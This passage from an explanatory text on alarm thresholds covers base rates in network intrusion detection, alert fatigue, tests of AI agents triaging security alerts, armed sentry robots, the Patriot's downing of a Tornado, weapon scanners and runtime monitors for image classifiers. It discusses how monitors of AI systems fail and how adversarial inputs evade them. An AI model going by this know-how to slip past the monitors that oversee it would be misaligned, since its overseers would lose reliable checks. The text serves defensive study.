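precision = (base rate × detection rate) / [base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

The example is a small site with a few tens of workstations, which logs a million records a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. That makes 20 harmful records in a million, or 2 in 100,000. If the system detects every attack and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, then

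precision = 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.02

and 98% of the alarms are false. The table below extends the calculation, treating ten records as one event, so that the site has 100,000 events a day.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision with perfect detection | Precision with 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
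| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

Precision depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. For at least half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate has to be lower than about the base rate times the detection rate, which here means 2 in 100,000 at best. An organisation that follows Neyman and Pearson and caps false alarms at 0.1% may think that strict, but at this site it would get 50 false alarms for every real one. (A chatbot company looking for dangerous people among its users faces the same arithmetic.)

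Few scores separate attacks from ordinary traffic well enough to meet this standard. With the normal curves described earlier, a monitor with d′ = 2 would detect only about 1% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Detecting 70% at that rate would take a d′ of about 4.8. Axelsson compared this target with published test results and found that the anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close, including the best one in the DARPA test. But Axelsson suspected that the test overstated their performance, because it varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic. Unfamiliar harmless traffic might have set off many more false alarms.

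### Changing what gets counted

Axelsson called these probabilities subjective, and they remain hard to check. Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022) write in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* that researchers still have no historical statistics on how common attacks are in real networks.

A monitor's measured precision depends partly on what is counted. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, its network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts, of which 1,114, or about 0.01%, belonged to successful attacks. At least another 27% came from failed attempts, nearly all of them automated scans. Precision was therefore either 0.01% or at least 27%, depending on whether a failed attempt counts as harmful. Three attacks produced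 all 1,114 alerts, and one of them produced 1,101, so counting alerts gives that attack far more weight than counting incidents would.

Grouping alerts into incidents raises the base rate much more than it raises precision. Suppose that Axelsson's site has 30 machines, that each day's two attacks hit different ones, and that the system now flags a machine if any of its events sets off an alarm. The base rate rises from 2 in 100,000 events to 2 in 30 machines. But with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per event, the system also flags 96% of the harmless machines. Analysts have about 29 machines to check instead of 102 alerts, but precision rises only from 2% to 7%.

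Grouping helps more when it reveals a pattern that single alerts lack. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be innocent, but all three on one computer within a day suggest an infection. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested this idea on eight sets of alerts, most of them from artificial test networks. Their method scores an alert higher if the same machine has produced many alerts or many types of alert, if the alert type is rare or irregular, and if the rule's author rated it severe. Its average area under the ROC curve was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. This is a large improvement in ranking, but the area under the curve ignores the base rate, so it doesn't show what share of the top-ranked alerts are real attacks.

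Grouping can also discard evidence from alerts. The monitor in Illinois merged each attacker's scans into a single summary alert that left out which computers had been scanned. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of alerts until they searched the much larger connection logs, which the centre keeps for two years.

Another way to raise precision when attacks are rare is to require two detectors to agree. If each detects 70% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and their errors are independent, then both raise a false alarm on only one harmless event in a million. Precision at Axelsson's site rises from 1.4% to 91%, although the share of attacks missed also rises, from 30% to 51%. Most of the gain in precision depends on independence, because precision is only 9% if one in ten of the first detector's false alarms also sets off the second. Unfamiliar inputs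 are likely to cause such shared errors, since a new backup program may set off every detector at once, and all of them may miss a new attack.

Still, combining weak detectors can work very well on the attacks they cover. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined alert data at a company with more than 50,000 employees and found all 592 known attacks with only two false positives. Their model would have had no alerts to combine for an attack that set off none of the underlying detectors.

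### More of the same, or something new

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so few working networks used anomaly detection despite so much research on it. Their main answer was that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than at finding novelty. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and treats anything outside them as an attack. This assumes a closed world, in which the examples cover everything normal, but ordinary network traffic varies enormously from one hour to the next.

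They also pointed to the cost of errors. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, whereas each false alert takes up an analyst's time and a single miss can be disastrous. And an alert that merely marks something as unusual leaves the analyst to work out what it means. Sommer and Paxson did not reject machine learning, but they advised researchers to aim it at narrow, well-understood targets. (*ML Defender* cites them in support of the view that learned detectors need no prior knowledge of a threat, which is close to the opposite of their argument.)

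In reply, Rimmer and colleagues defend anomaly detection as indispensable, because attacks keep changing and signatures cannot cover the ones that nobody has seen. But they concede that no model can describe all harmless behaviour, and that live traffic collected for training always contains some attacks unless someone removes them. They also concede that scanning is now so common that it is hardly anomalous. Attack traffic lies further from the norm on average, but its distribution overlaps heavily with that of harmless traffic, and they accept that a detected anomaly is most probably a false alert.

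They propose building detectors for particular threats, such as an intruder copying large amounts of data out of the network, and combining them with signatures. This is a good answer, though narrower than the original promise. A detector for data theft can catch an intruder who got in by an entirely new route, because its designer anticipated the theft, but it is much less useful against an attacker with a new aim.

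### How many alerts analysts get

The centre in Illinois averaged 134,000 alerts a day from 2018 to 2020 and about 24,000 a day afterwards. In the later period, an automatic system handled 45% of the alerts, mostly by blocking the sender. That left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had worked on nothing else for eight hours a day, seven days a week, they would have had about 19 seconds for each alert. The centre runs an unusually open network, but *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI triage, reports that security operations centres often get tens of thousands of alerts a day.

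At least 49% of the later alerts in Illinois were what analysts call benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches an event that has an acceptable explanation. About 2.7 million came from outside testers engaged by the centre to probe its defences. Most of those concerned Log4j, a serious software flaw that became public in late 2021. When a new kind of attack becomes known, harmless checks for it can therefore fill the queue with alerts just when analysts most need to find real attacks.

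Another 24% of the alerts remained unexplained even after Yang and colleagues had worked through them with the centre's staff, so nobody knew whether they were real attacks or false alarms. Precision is usually calculated as if this were known for every alert.

### How false alarms turn into misses

A monitor's miss rate counts only the attacks that set off no alarm. The organisation also misses an attack if nobody reads the alert or if somebody reads and dismisses it. Yang and colleagues cite the data breach at the retailer Target, where security staff failed to act on alerts that could have warned them.

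Lowering the threshold can increase the number of attacks that get through. Suppose that analysts at Axelsson's site can investigate 20 alerts a day. At a high threshold, the system detects 50% of attacks and raises ten false alarms a day, so analysts can investigate every alert and catch all the attacks it detects. At a lower threshold, it detects 90% of attacks but raises 100 false alarms a day. Analysts who pick alerts at random can then investigate only about a fifth of them, so they catch only 18% of attacks. The overall miss rate rises from 50% to 82%, even though the monitor's own miss rate falls from 50% to 10%.

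Ranking the alerts avoids this problem because analysts can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. Uetz and colleagues recommend this instead of a fixed threshold. Staffing then effectively sets the threshold, but analysts won't reach a new attack if its unremarkable score puts it far down the list.

Analysts may also become worse at judging the alerts they do read, which is part of alert fatigue. Axelsson expected operators to lose faith in a system once half of its alarms were false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested a similar idea with 51 volunteers, mostly recruited through a university. The volunteers judged 50 alerts about users who had apparently logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

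The second group took 40% longer, and the median precision of the alerts they escalated was 0.33, compared with 0.80 in the first group. They did not catch significantly fewer attacks. Some of them seem to have escalated anything doubtful to be safe, rather than ignoring alarms. This is only weak evidence against Axelsson's guess, because each person in the second group saw just seven real attacks, nobody worked for more than an hour, and in Illinois well over 99% of alerts had nothing to do with a successful attack. Layman and Roden cite an earlier experiment on malicious emails in which detection did decline when 99% of the messages were harmless, much as baggage screeners miss more weapons when weapons are rare.

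False alarms can lead to misses through exclusions as well as through fatigue. When a rule fires too often, an engineer usually adds an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in the circumstances that caused the false alarms. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, followed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Each exclusion was probably sensible when it was written. But exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only cover for a type of attack, so maintainers do not seem to have weighed what each one might let through. An exclusion brings immediate relief from false alarms, and the misses it causes may never be noticed.

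### Letting AI close alerts

A language model might be able to read every alert when analysts cannot. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of them caused by attacks. The agents could search the surrounding logs before they closed or escalated each alert. Five common agent designs wrongly closed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. Often an agent searched for related activity, found nothing and treated that as evidence that the alert was false, although it might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 errors and introduced 79.

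Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third makes the final decision. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, because a closed alert may never be reviewed again. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

That is a large improvement, but the test contained little that was unfamiliar. Two rules about web-server errors accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and for none of the harmless ones. Anyone who knew this could have escalated only the alerts from those two rules and missed just 2.2% of the attack alerts. Attacks caused 18% of the alerts in the test, compared with about 0.01% in Illinois. The new system wrongly escalated only about 1% of harmless alerts, but at the Illinois base rate more than 99% of its escalations would be false.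 It would still cut the daily queue from nearly 14,000 alerts to about 150, which nine people could read.

Balanced tests make the base rate even harder to see. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, on 100 alerts, half of them real attacks. The model recognised all 50 attacks and wrongly flagged 4 of the 50 harmless alerts, for an accuracy of 96%. In Illinois, the same 8% false alarm rate would mean about 1,100 false escalations a day. Newer models may well do better, but they need testing on streams where attacks are as rare as in practice.

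### Attackers who choose what to look like

Unlike a tumour, an intruder can adapt to avoid detection. Axelsson noted that once a detector is on sale, its makers cannot keep its signatures secret, and more capable attackers will vary their methods accordingly. Some unfamiliar inputs are therefore deliberate, and records from before the monitor was installed will understate how often unfamiliar inputs occur.

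Suppose a system catches 95% of known attacks and 10% of new ones, and that one past attack in 20 was new. Its designers would predict a miss rate of about 9%. If attackers learn that the known methods no longer work, and half of all attacks become new, the miss rate rises to 47.5%. It rises only because the mixture of attacks has changed, since the system detects each kind as well as before. Retuning the threshold on last year's attacks would not help much, because attackers have moved away from those methods.

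Anomaly detection gives attackers a reason to look normal. Axelsson warned that an intruder might teach a learning system to accept malicious activity as ordinary. Someone who logs in with a stolen password may match no signature and resemble a legitimate user. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that 79% of the intrusions it detected in 2024 involved no malware and relied on methods such as credential abuse. In Illinois, seven of the eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 began with compromised accounts. Four of the eleven were impossible to detect from the network alerts, so no threshold on those alerts would have caught them.

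About three-quarters of the addresses that the centre in Illinois blocked were active for only one day, and most of the traffic was crude scanning. Past base rates are probably a fair guide to this background noise, but a poor one to the few skilled intruders who do the most damage. Averaging the two groups makes the threat look more predictable than it is.

Even a skilled intruder has to act after getting in, and those actions are often familiar. One of the eleven attacks used a previously unknown flaw. The network monitor still caught it because the intruder then scanned other computers and set off 18 alerts.

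## Sentry machines: robots, air defence and weapon detectors judging unidentified intruders

A false alarm from a sentry can bring armed officers, gunfire or a missile, while a false alert on a computer network takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. Sentries also meet people and aircraft that their sensors can detect without showing who they are or what they intend. The amount of evidence needed depends on the response it will trigger, so a single threshold for every response is a poor design. Engineers at a US Navy laboratory in San Diego were already using more than one threshold in the 1980s.

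### ROBART: one threat score from 82 sensors

ROBART II was an indoor security robot that the laboratory used for research from 1982 to 1992. Its designers wanted sensitive motion detectors without constant nuisance alarms, which have harmless causes. They assumed that a real intruder would set off several kinds of sensor in the same direction, while a harmless disturbance would usually set off only one.

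Smurlo and Everett (1992), in *Intelligent Security Assessment for a Mobile Robot*, describe a version with 48 infrared detectors, 24 sonar units, six microwave detectors, three microphones and a video camera. The program turns their readings into a threat score as follows:

1. Each sensor has a starting weight based on its past reliability. Infrared detectors count for more because they rarely raise nuisance alarms indoors. Microwave detectors count for less because their signals bounce off walls and give a poor sense of direction.
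2. The program looks for purposeful motion. It raises an active sensor's weight if the neighbouring sensor is also active, and raises it further if neighbours were active shortly before, as they would be when somebody walks past.
3. It divides the surroundings into 24 wedge-shaped zones and gives each zone the weights of the sensors that cover it. A sensor on the border between two zones gives half its weight to each.
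4. If two kinds of sensor are active in the same zone, it increases their weights there: new weight = old weight + K × (weight from the first kind + weight from the second kind), where K is a constant.
5. It adds up the weights in each zone and takes the highest total, or the highest of the past four seconds if that is greater.
6. It adds a bonus for recent activity, up to a fixed maximum. The bonus lets a series of weak disturbances raise an alarm that none of them would raise alone.

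If the final score exceeds the alarm threshold, the program alerts the operator and draws a line on a map towards the disturbance. Smurlo and Everett chose the weights so that purposeful motion picked up by an infrared detector brings the score just short of the threshold, and any active microwave detector then raises it above. The video camera cannot raise an alarm by itself.

The camera has its own, lower threshold. It stays off to save power until the score reaches a warning level, then turns on and points towards the disturbance. A false alarm at this level uses some battery power but disturbs nobody. *Intelligent security assessment system*, the patent behind the design, also describes one threshold for turning on the high-resolution sensors and another for declaring an intrusion.

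*ROBART II* (Everett and Bianchini, 1987) describes software that recalculated the alarm threshold from the sensors in use, the surrounding conditions and the time of day. This fits the theory, since a person in a warehouse is more likely to be an intruder at three in the morning than at noon. *Intelligent Security Assessment for a Mobile Sentry Robot* (Alderson, Priebe and colleagues, 1988) also describes a threshold that the software computed as it ran, whereas the 1992 version compared the score with a value fixed in advance.

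Smurlo and Everett report that the system detected 99% of intruders and recorded no nuisance alarms. They tested it indoors, on one robot, and don't give the number of trials or hours of running. At the usual 95% confidence level, one miss in 100 trials would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 5%, and a hundred hours without a nuisance alarm would be compatible with about five a week. The result is encouraging for a prototype, but it is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a different building.

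*Early User Appraisal of the MDARS Interior Robot*, by Laird, Everett and colleagues, describes a later trial in which a successor robot patrolled a working warehouse at an army depot in Alabama in 1998. After several months of reliable service, the robot began to report intruders with high certainty when nobody was there. Dust from worn electrical brushes was causing short circuits in the rotating sensor unit, a fault the design had not anticipated. The infrared and microwave detectors both sat on that unit, so one fault could presumably cause errors in both.

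Even a perfect score would have measured only whether a person was present. A burglar and an employee who had come back for a coat would both score highly, so the operator had to tell them apart. This limitation mattered more for the next robot, ROBART III, which carried a six-barrelled air gun for non-lethal darts and pellets. *An automated security response robot*, by Ciccimaro, Everett and colleagues, describes two ways of firing it. In manual mode the operator decided, while in automatic mode the robot fired once it had locked onto the same target for a set time and other sensors had confirmed the intruder. Both conditions make it more certain that somebody is there, but neither is evidence that the person is dangerous.

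### The SGR-A1: what the machine decides

South Korea developed the SGR-A1, a stationary armed sentry robot made by Samsung, for its border with North Korea. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explains that such machines recognise people mainly by heat and movement and cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender. According to SIPRI, it only alerts an operator, who takes control, warns the person through a loudspeaker and decides whether to fire. Each robot reportedly needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

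Most public accounts agree that a person decides whether to shoot. Human Rights Watch (2012) says the sentry fires if a human gives the command, and in TribLive's *Militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*, Samsung says that person is in a remote bunker. But Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, cites reports that the robot could also select and shoot targets by itself while an operator supervised. In 2007, the leader of the team that built it said that a human "should" make the ultimate decision, which suggests that the robot could make it instead. Samsung denied in 2007 and again in 2010 that the robot had this ability. Velez-Green concludes that outsiders cannot be sure, and adds that neither the company nor the government could comfortably admit to such a function.

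The accounts also conflict on whether the robot was deployed in the demilitarised zone, the strip of land between the two Koreas, and whether it could warn people before firing. Gizmodo's *South Korea's DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* reported that Seoul had stationed an armed unit in the zone. SIPRI says that the 1953 armistice forbids such weapons there, that the army never fielded the SGR-A1 in the zone, and that the model has since been retired. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* found no sign in 2007 that the robot could give a warning, but later descriptions include a spoken challenge.

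The robot's rule for classifying people is clearer. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, it treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy by default, then tries to identify the person by voice. Velez-Green defends this presumption because the zone is so heavily fortified that civilians do not go there, and most refugees from the North have to travel through China. In signal detection terms, the designers assumed a base rate of hostile intruders close to 100%, so detecting a person was almost the same as detecting an enemy. Velez-Green accepts that the same assumption would be wrong on the US-Mexico border.

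Air defence forces similarly declare strips of airspace off limits to friendly aircraft, so that missile crews can treat anything inside as hostile. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) notes that aircraft still violated the army's air defence areas numerous times in the 1991 Gulf War. An exclusion zone makes an intruder more likely to be hostile, but it also makes a harmless intruder much harder to recognise. In Korea, a harmless intruder would probably be a defector, who may be unable to raise both arms if wounded or carrying a child.

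The main argument for letting the machine shoot anyway is speed. Velez-Green points out that simultaneous intrusions could overwhelm the operators, and that a sniper might escape before the machine gets permission to fire. But he concedes that an operator with an off switch would probably use it only after the first mistaken shooting.

DODAAM, another South Korean company, designed its Super aEgis II sentry to detect, warn and shoot without human help. SIPRI reports that prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company then added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and give the command to fire. DODAAM says all current users have chosen that mode.

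### The Patriot and the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry's findings on how a friendly aircraft met every condition for being classified as a hostile missile.

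The Patriot's computer classified radar tracks by flight profile and other characteristics. One category was the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so would threaten the battery itself. The criteria for this category were very broad because the army had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile fitted these criteria, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them.

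Another criterion was the lack of a reply to an electronic query. Military aircraft carry equipment called identification friend or foe (IFF), which answers radio signals from friendly forces. The battery sent a query and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew could not follow the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF because they did not know about the failure.

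All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. With better information, the crew would probably have recognised the aircraft as a friendly one with broken IFF.

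The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats rather than the threats in Iraq or how to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew that shot down the jet had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". In a statement to Parliament, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) listed the wide criteria and the weak rules of engagement among the causes. The error was largely in the threshold, which other people had set long before the crew saw the track.

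The inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. But the Patriot belonged to the US Army, and most of the recommendations in the published summary concern things that Britain controlled. They included having the RAF test every aircraft's IFF with a query after take-off and modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. Planners and operations staff were to coordinate better on the use of airspace, and British liaison officers were to follow up on any changes the Americans made. By May 2004, the ministry was putting the recommendations into practice. Another Patriot engagement had killed a US Navy pilot, Nathan White, on 2 April 2003 (The Register, 2004).

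### Why silence is weak evidence

A decade before the Tornado was lost, the Office of Technology Assessment had pointed out that when the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft is likely to be friendly, so a missing IFF reply probably doesn't justify firing.

Suppose, for illustration, that one radar track in 1,000 is a hostile missile, that hostile missiles never answer a query, and that 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer. About 95% of silent tracks are then friendly. If every hostile missile also fits the flight-profile criteria, and 10% of friendly aircraft do too, two-thirds of the silent tracks that fit are still friendly. Tightening the criteria so that only 1% of friendly aircraft fit them reduces the friendly share to about a sixth. This assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent and that the tighter criteria still catch every hostile missile, which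 they might not if the enemy had acquired an unexpected model.

Patriot crews in 1991 had avoided such mistakes by following a standing order not to fire at aircraft, and no ground-based missile shot down a friendly aircraft. The order also meant that the Patriot played essentially no part in defending against aircraft. It might not have saved the Tornado, though, because the computer had labelled the Tornado a missile. A rule that protects one category does not protect an unfamiliar input that the monitor has put in another category.

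Waiting is also risky. If the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, hesitation could have killed the Patriot crew, and they had no way to ask the Tornado's pilot directly. But a crew that waits ten seconds can still fire afterwards, and a missile strike can't be undone. When more evidence is about to arrive, an irreversible response should have to be better than waiting for that evidence, as well as better than doing nothing.

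Tanks can carry active protection systems, which shoot down incoming projectiles. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched at least 400 metres away. No person can approve each shot at that speed, so designers must set the threshold in advance. They can be more confident in that threshold because few harmless things fly at a tank with the speed and trajectory of a missile, whereas people at a border and returning aircraft are much harder to distinguish from threats.

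### Evolv: raising the sensitivity after a miss

Weapon scanners in schools and stations seem to pose a milder version of the problem, since a false alarm usually leads to a bag search. Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that don't require visitors to empty their pockets. In a November 2024 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of making deceptive claims about how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings.

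The complaint describes a school where a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student was stabbed with it. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which lowered its alarm threshold, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that rate means that the scanner flagged half of the unarmed students, a school of 1,000 would have to make about 500 unnecessary searches every morning. Even if one student in 1,000 carried a knife and the scanner always found it, only about one alarm in 500 would be correct.

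The officials' reaction is understandable, because a child was injured after the miss, while the false alarms mostly wasted time. But the low-prevalence effect suggests that staff who search hundreds of harmless bags a day may search them less carefully. Schools are also a difficult setting for these scanners, because students carry laptops, binders and water bottles every day, and the FTC cited false alarms on all three.

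New York City tried the scanners in 20 subway stations for about a month in 2024. The police reported 2,749 scans, which produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. The false alarm rate was about 4%, far below the rate at the school, and about 9% of the alarms were correct if every knife counts as a success. The subway carries more than three million passengers on a typical weekday, so scanning all of them would produce roughly 130,000 false alarms a day at that rate. The figures don't measure how many weapons the scanners missed.

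The FTC case ended in a settlement that restricted what Evolv could claim and allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. The settlement left the choice of sensitivity to customers. This is reasonable in principle, because a school knows better than a manufacturer how many searches it can manage, but the school needs accurate figures for missed weapons and false alarms at each setting.

### Baltimore: a cancelled alarm that still brought the police

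In October 2025, software scanning security camera footage at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student as carrying a gun. He had been holding a bag of crisps. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel and handcuffed him before they discovered the mistake.

According to news reports, staff at Omnilert, which supplies the software, reviewed the image and passed it to the school district's safety team, who found no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise the alert had been cancelled and contacted the school's police officer, who called the local police. Omnilert apologised for the distress but said the process had worked as intended.

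The first reviewers made an understandable mistake, because a crumpled bag in a blurred image can look like a gun. The second group judged correctly, but their decision did not stop the response. Human review works as deferral only if the next step has to wait for it. Here, an alert could reach someone with the power to call the police while others were still checking it, or after they had dismissed it.

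Sending an alert to several people at once lowers the effective threshold for a response. If three people each have a 10% chance of acting on a particular false alarm, and any of them can call the police, the chance that somebody does is 27%. A safer arrangement would send the image to one trained reviewer first and call the police only if that person confirms the alert, with a short time limit in case the reviewer is away. The delay would matter in a real shooting, which is a good reason to have reviewers on duty whenever the software is running, but doesn't justify sending armed officers on an unconfirmed alert.

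### A separate threshold for each response

These cases suggest a ladder of responses, each with its own threshold. The sentry can watch more closely, challenge the person, alert somebody who may use force, or act. By the same cost rule as for a single threshold, a step up the ladder is worthwhile when

P(hostile) > L / (L + G)

L is the extra harm the step does if the person is harmless, and G is the harm it prevents if the person is hostile. The table uses invented values, with G set at 100 for every step.

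| Response | Harm if the person is harmless (L) | Probability of hostility needed |
|---|---|---|
| Watch: turn a camera, wake more sensors | 1 | 1% |
| Challenge: ask for a code, search a bag | 10 | 9% |
| Alert: send armed officers | 100 | 50% |
| Act: fire a weapon | 10,000 | 99% |

An unidentified person can easily pass the first two thresholds. Passing the last requires positive evidence of hostility, such as an attack in progress, because a lack of identification alone will rarely raise the probability that far. Even a computed probability of 99% may be very unreliable for an unfamiliar input. This matters less at the lower thresholds, where a mistake can be corrected. A challenge also produces new evidence, although a person may fail to answer because they are deaf, frightened or unable to understand the language.

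Where to set the alert threshold depends on who receives the alert. ROBART's alerts went to a guard at a console, who could look through a camera, so a fairly low threshold made sense. In Baltimore, the alert set off a series of responses that ended with drawn guns, so the threshold needed to be much higher.

The people who run a site can reasonably set the thresholds for watching and challenging, since they deal with most of the consequences of false alarms and can adjust the settings as they learn. Calling armed officers affects people who had no say in the settings, so a school district should agree that threshold with the police and publish the results. Decisions about lethal force should be made at a higher level. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that during joint operations the US Air Force typically set the rules for the army's Patriot batteries and wanted positive identification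 of an enemy before they fired. This gave the Air Force, whose pilots could be killed because of a false alarm, a say in when the batteries fired.

International law gives little specific guidance on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025) finds that more than a decade of talks has made limited progress. SIPRI's *Map of Practices* (2025) reports no binding international rules specific to military AI as of September 2025. Lawyers still disagree about whether a sentry like the SGR-A1 could lawfully fire without human approval. Some argue that it could not do so anywhere because it cannot recognise civilians, while others would allow it where civilians can reasonably be presumed absent.

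The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from this review if they target objects such as missiles and not people. A system that cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended must stop or ask an operator for further input.

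When a Patriot crew presses the launch button, a human is already making the decision to fire. In 2003, the crew had a minute to decide, their screen showed the symbol for a hostile missile, and they had been trained to trust it.

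## Monitors for image classifiers: choosing a threshold before the threat is known

Researchers can test alarm thresholds on image classifiers as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun the Tornado's last flight with tighter criteria. They train a network on ten kinds of object, set a threshold, show the network something new and count the mistakes.

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers want to use these networks in cars, surgical robots and drones, where a confident mistake can injure somebody. A runtime monitor checks each prediction as the network makes it and rejects those that look unreliable, so that the system can slow down or hand over to a person. Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should catch wrong predictions or unfamiliar inputs. Under the first definition, a miss is a wrong prediction that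 the monitor accepts, and a false alarm is a correct one that it rejects. The second counts accepted unfamiliar inputs as misses and rejected familiar ones as false alarms, whether or not the prediction was correct.

### Turning a prediction into a score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

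p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The simplest score is one minus the largest of these probabilities, so a confident prediction gets a low score. If the logits for cat, dog and truck are 5, 2 and 1, the network gives "cat" a probability of 94%, and the score is 0.06.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall size. Logits of 1, −2 and −3 also give "cat" 94%, although the evidence for every class is much weaker. The energy score keeps this information. It is the negative logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula, about −5.1 in the first case and −1.1 in the second. The higher score makes the second picture more suspicious.

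The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, not its logits. It measures how far a picture's features lie from the average for the nearest class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary together.

Each of these scores needs a threshold. The common default lets 95% of familiar data pass. This follows Neyman and Pearson's approach of fixing the false alarm rate, here at 5%, and the threshold can be set using only familiar data. But the 5% seems to be a convention for comparing methods, not the result of weighing false alarms against missed detections. At that rate, a monitor checking 30 familiar images a second would raise about 90 false alarms a minute.

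The default threshold also doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs a monitor misses. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At the 95% threshold, monitors that used scores based on the logits let through more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. A language model that classified pairs of sentences let through more than 90% of the examples from two unfamiliar collections.

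### Four ways to build the calibration set

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, asked what data an engineer should use to choose the threshold. They used three collections of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show objects and animals, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. For each collection they combined two networks, with accuracies from 73% to 93%, with four scores, which made 24 monitors in total. Three of the scores were those described above, and the fourth flags a picture whose features fall outside boxes drawn around those of the training images.

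Each monitor faced nine threats. Three were sets of images from classes the network had never learned. Three were changed conditions (extra brightness, blur and pixelation). The other three were adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the network misclassify it.

For every monitor and threat, Dang and colleagues built the calibration set in four ways:

- familiar images only
- familiar images plus the threat that the monitor would later face
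- familiar images plus the eight other threats
- familiar images plus all nine threats

Even the first set contains both correct and wrong predictions, because the networks misclassify some familiar images. The researchers always tested the threshold on fresh familiar images mixed with the one target threat.

The researchers first chose the threshold with the highest F1, a popular measure that combines precision with the detection rate. In 116 of 864 runs, that threshold rejected every test input. This can happen when the classifier makes many errors on the calibration set. If 80% of its predictions there are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.8, a detection rate of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. A monitor that catches 80% of the errors and rejects only 20% of the correct predictions is far more useful, but its F1 is lower, at 0.86.

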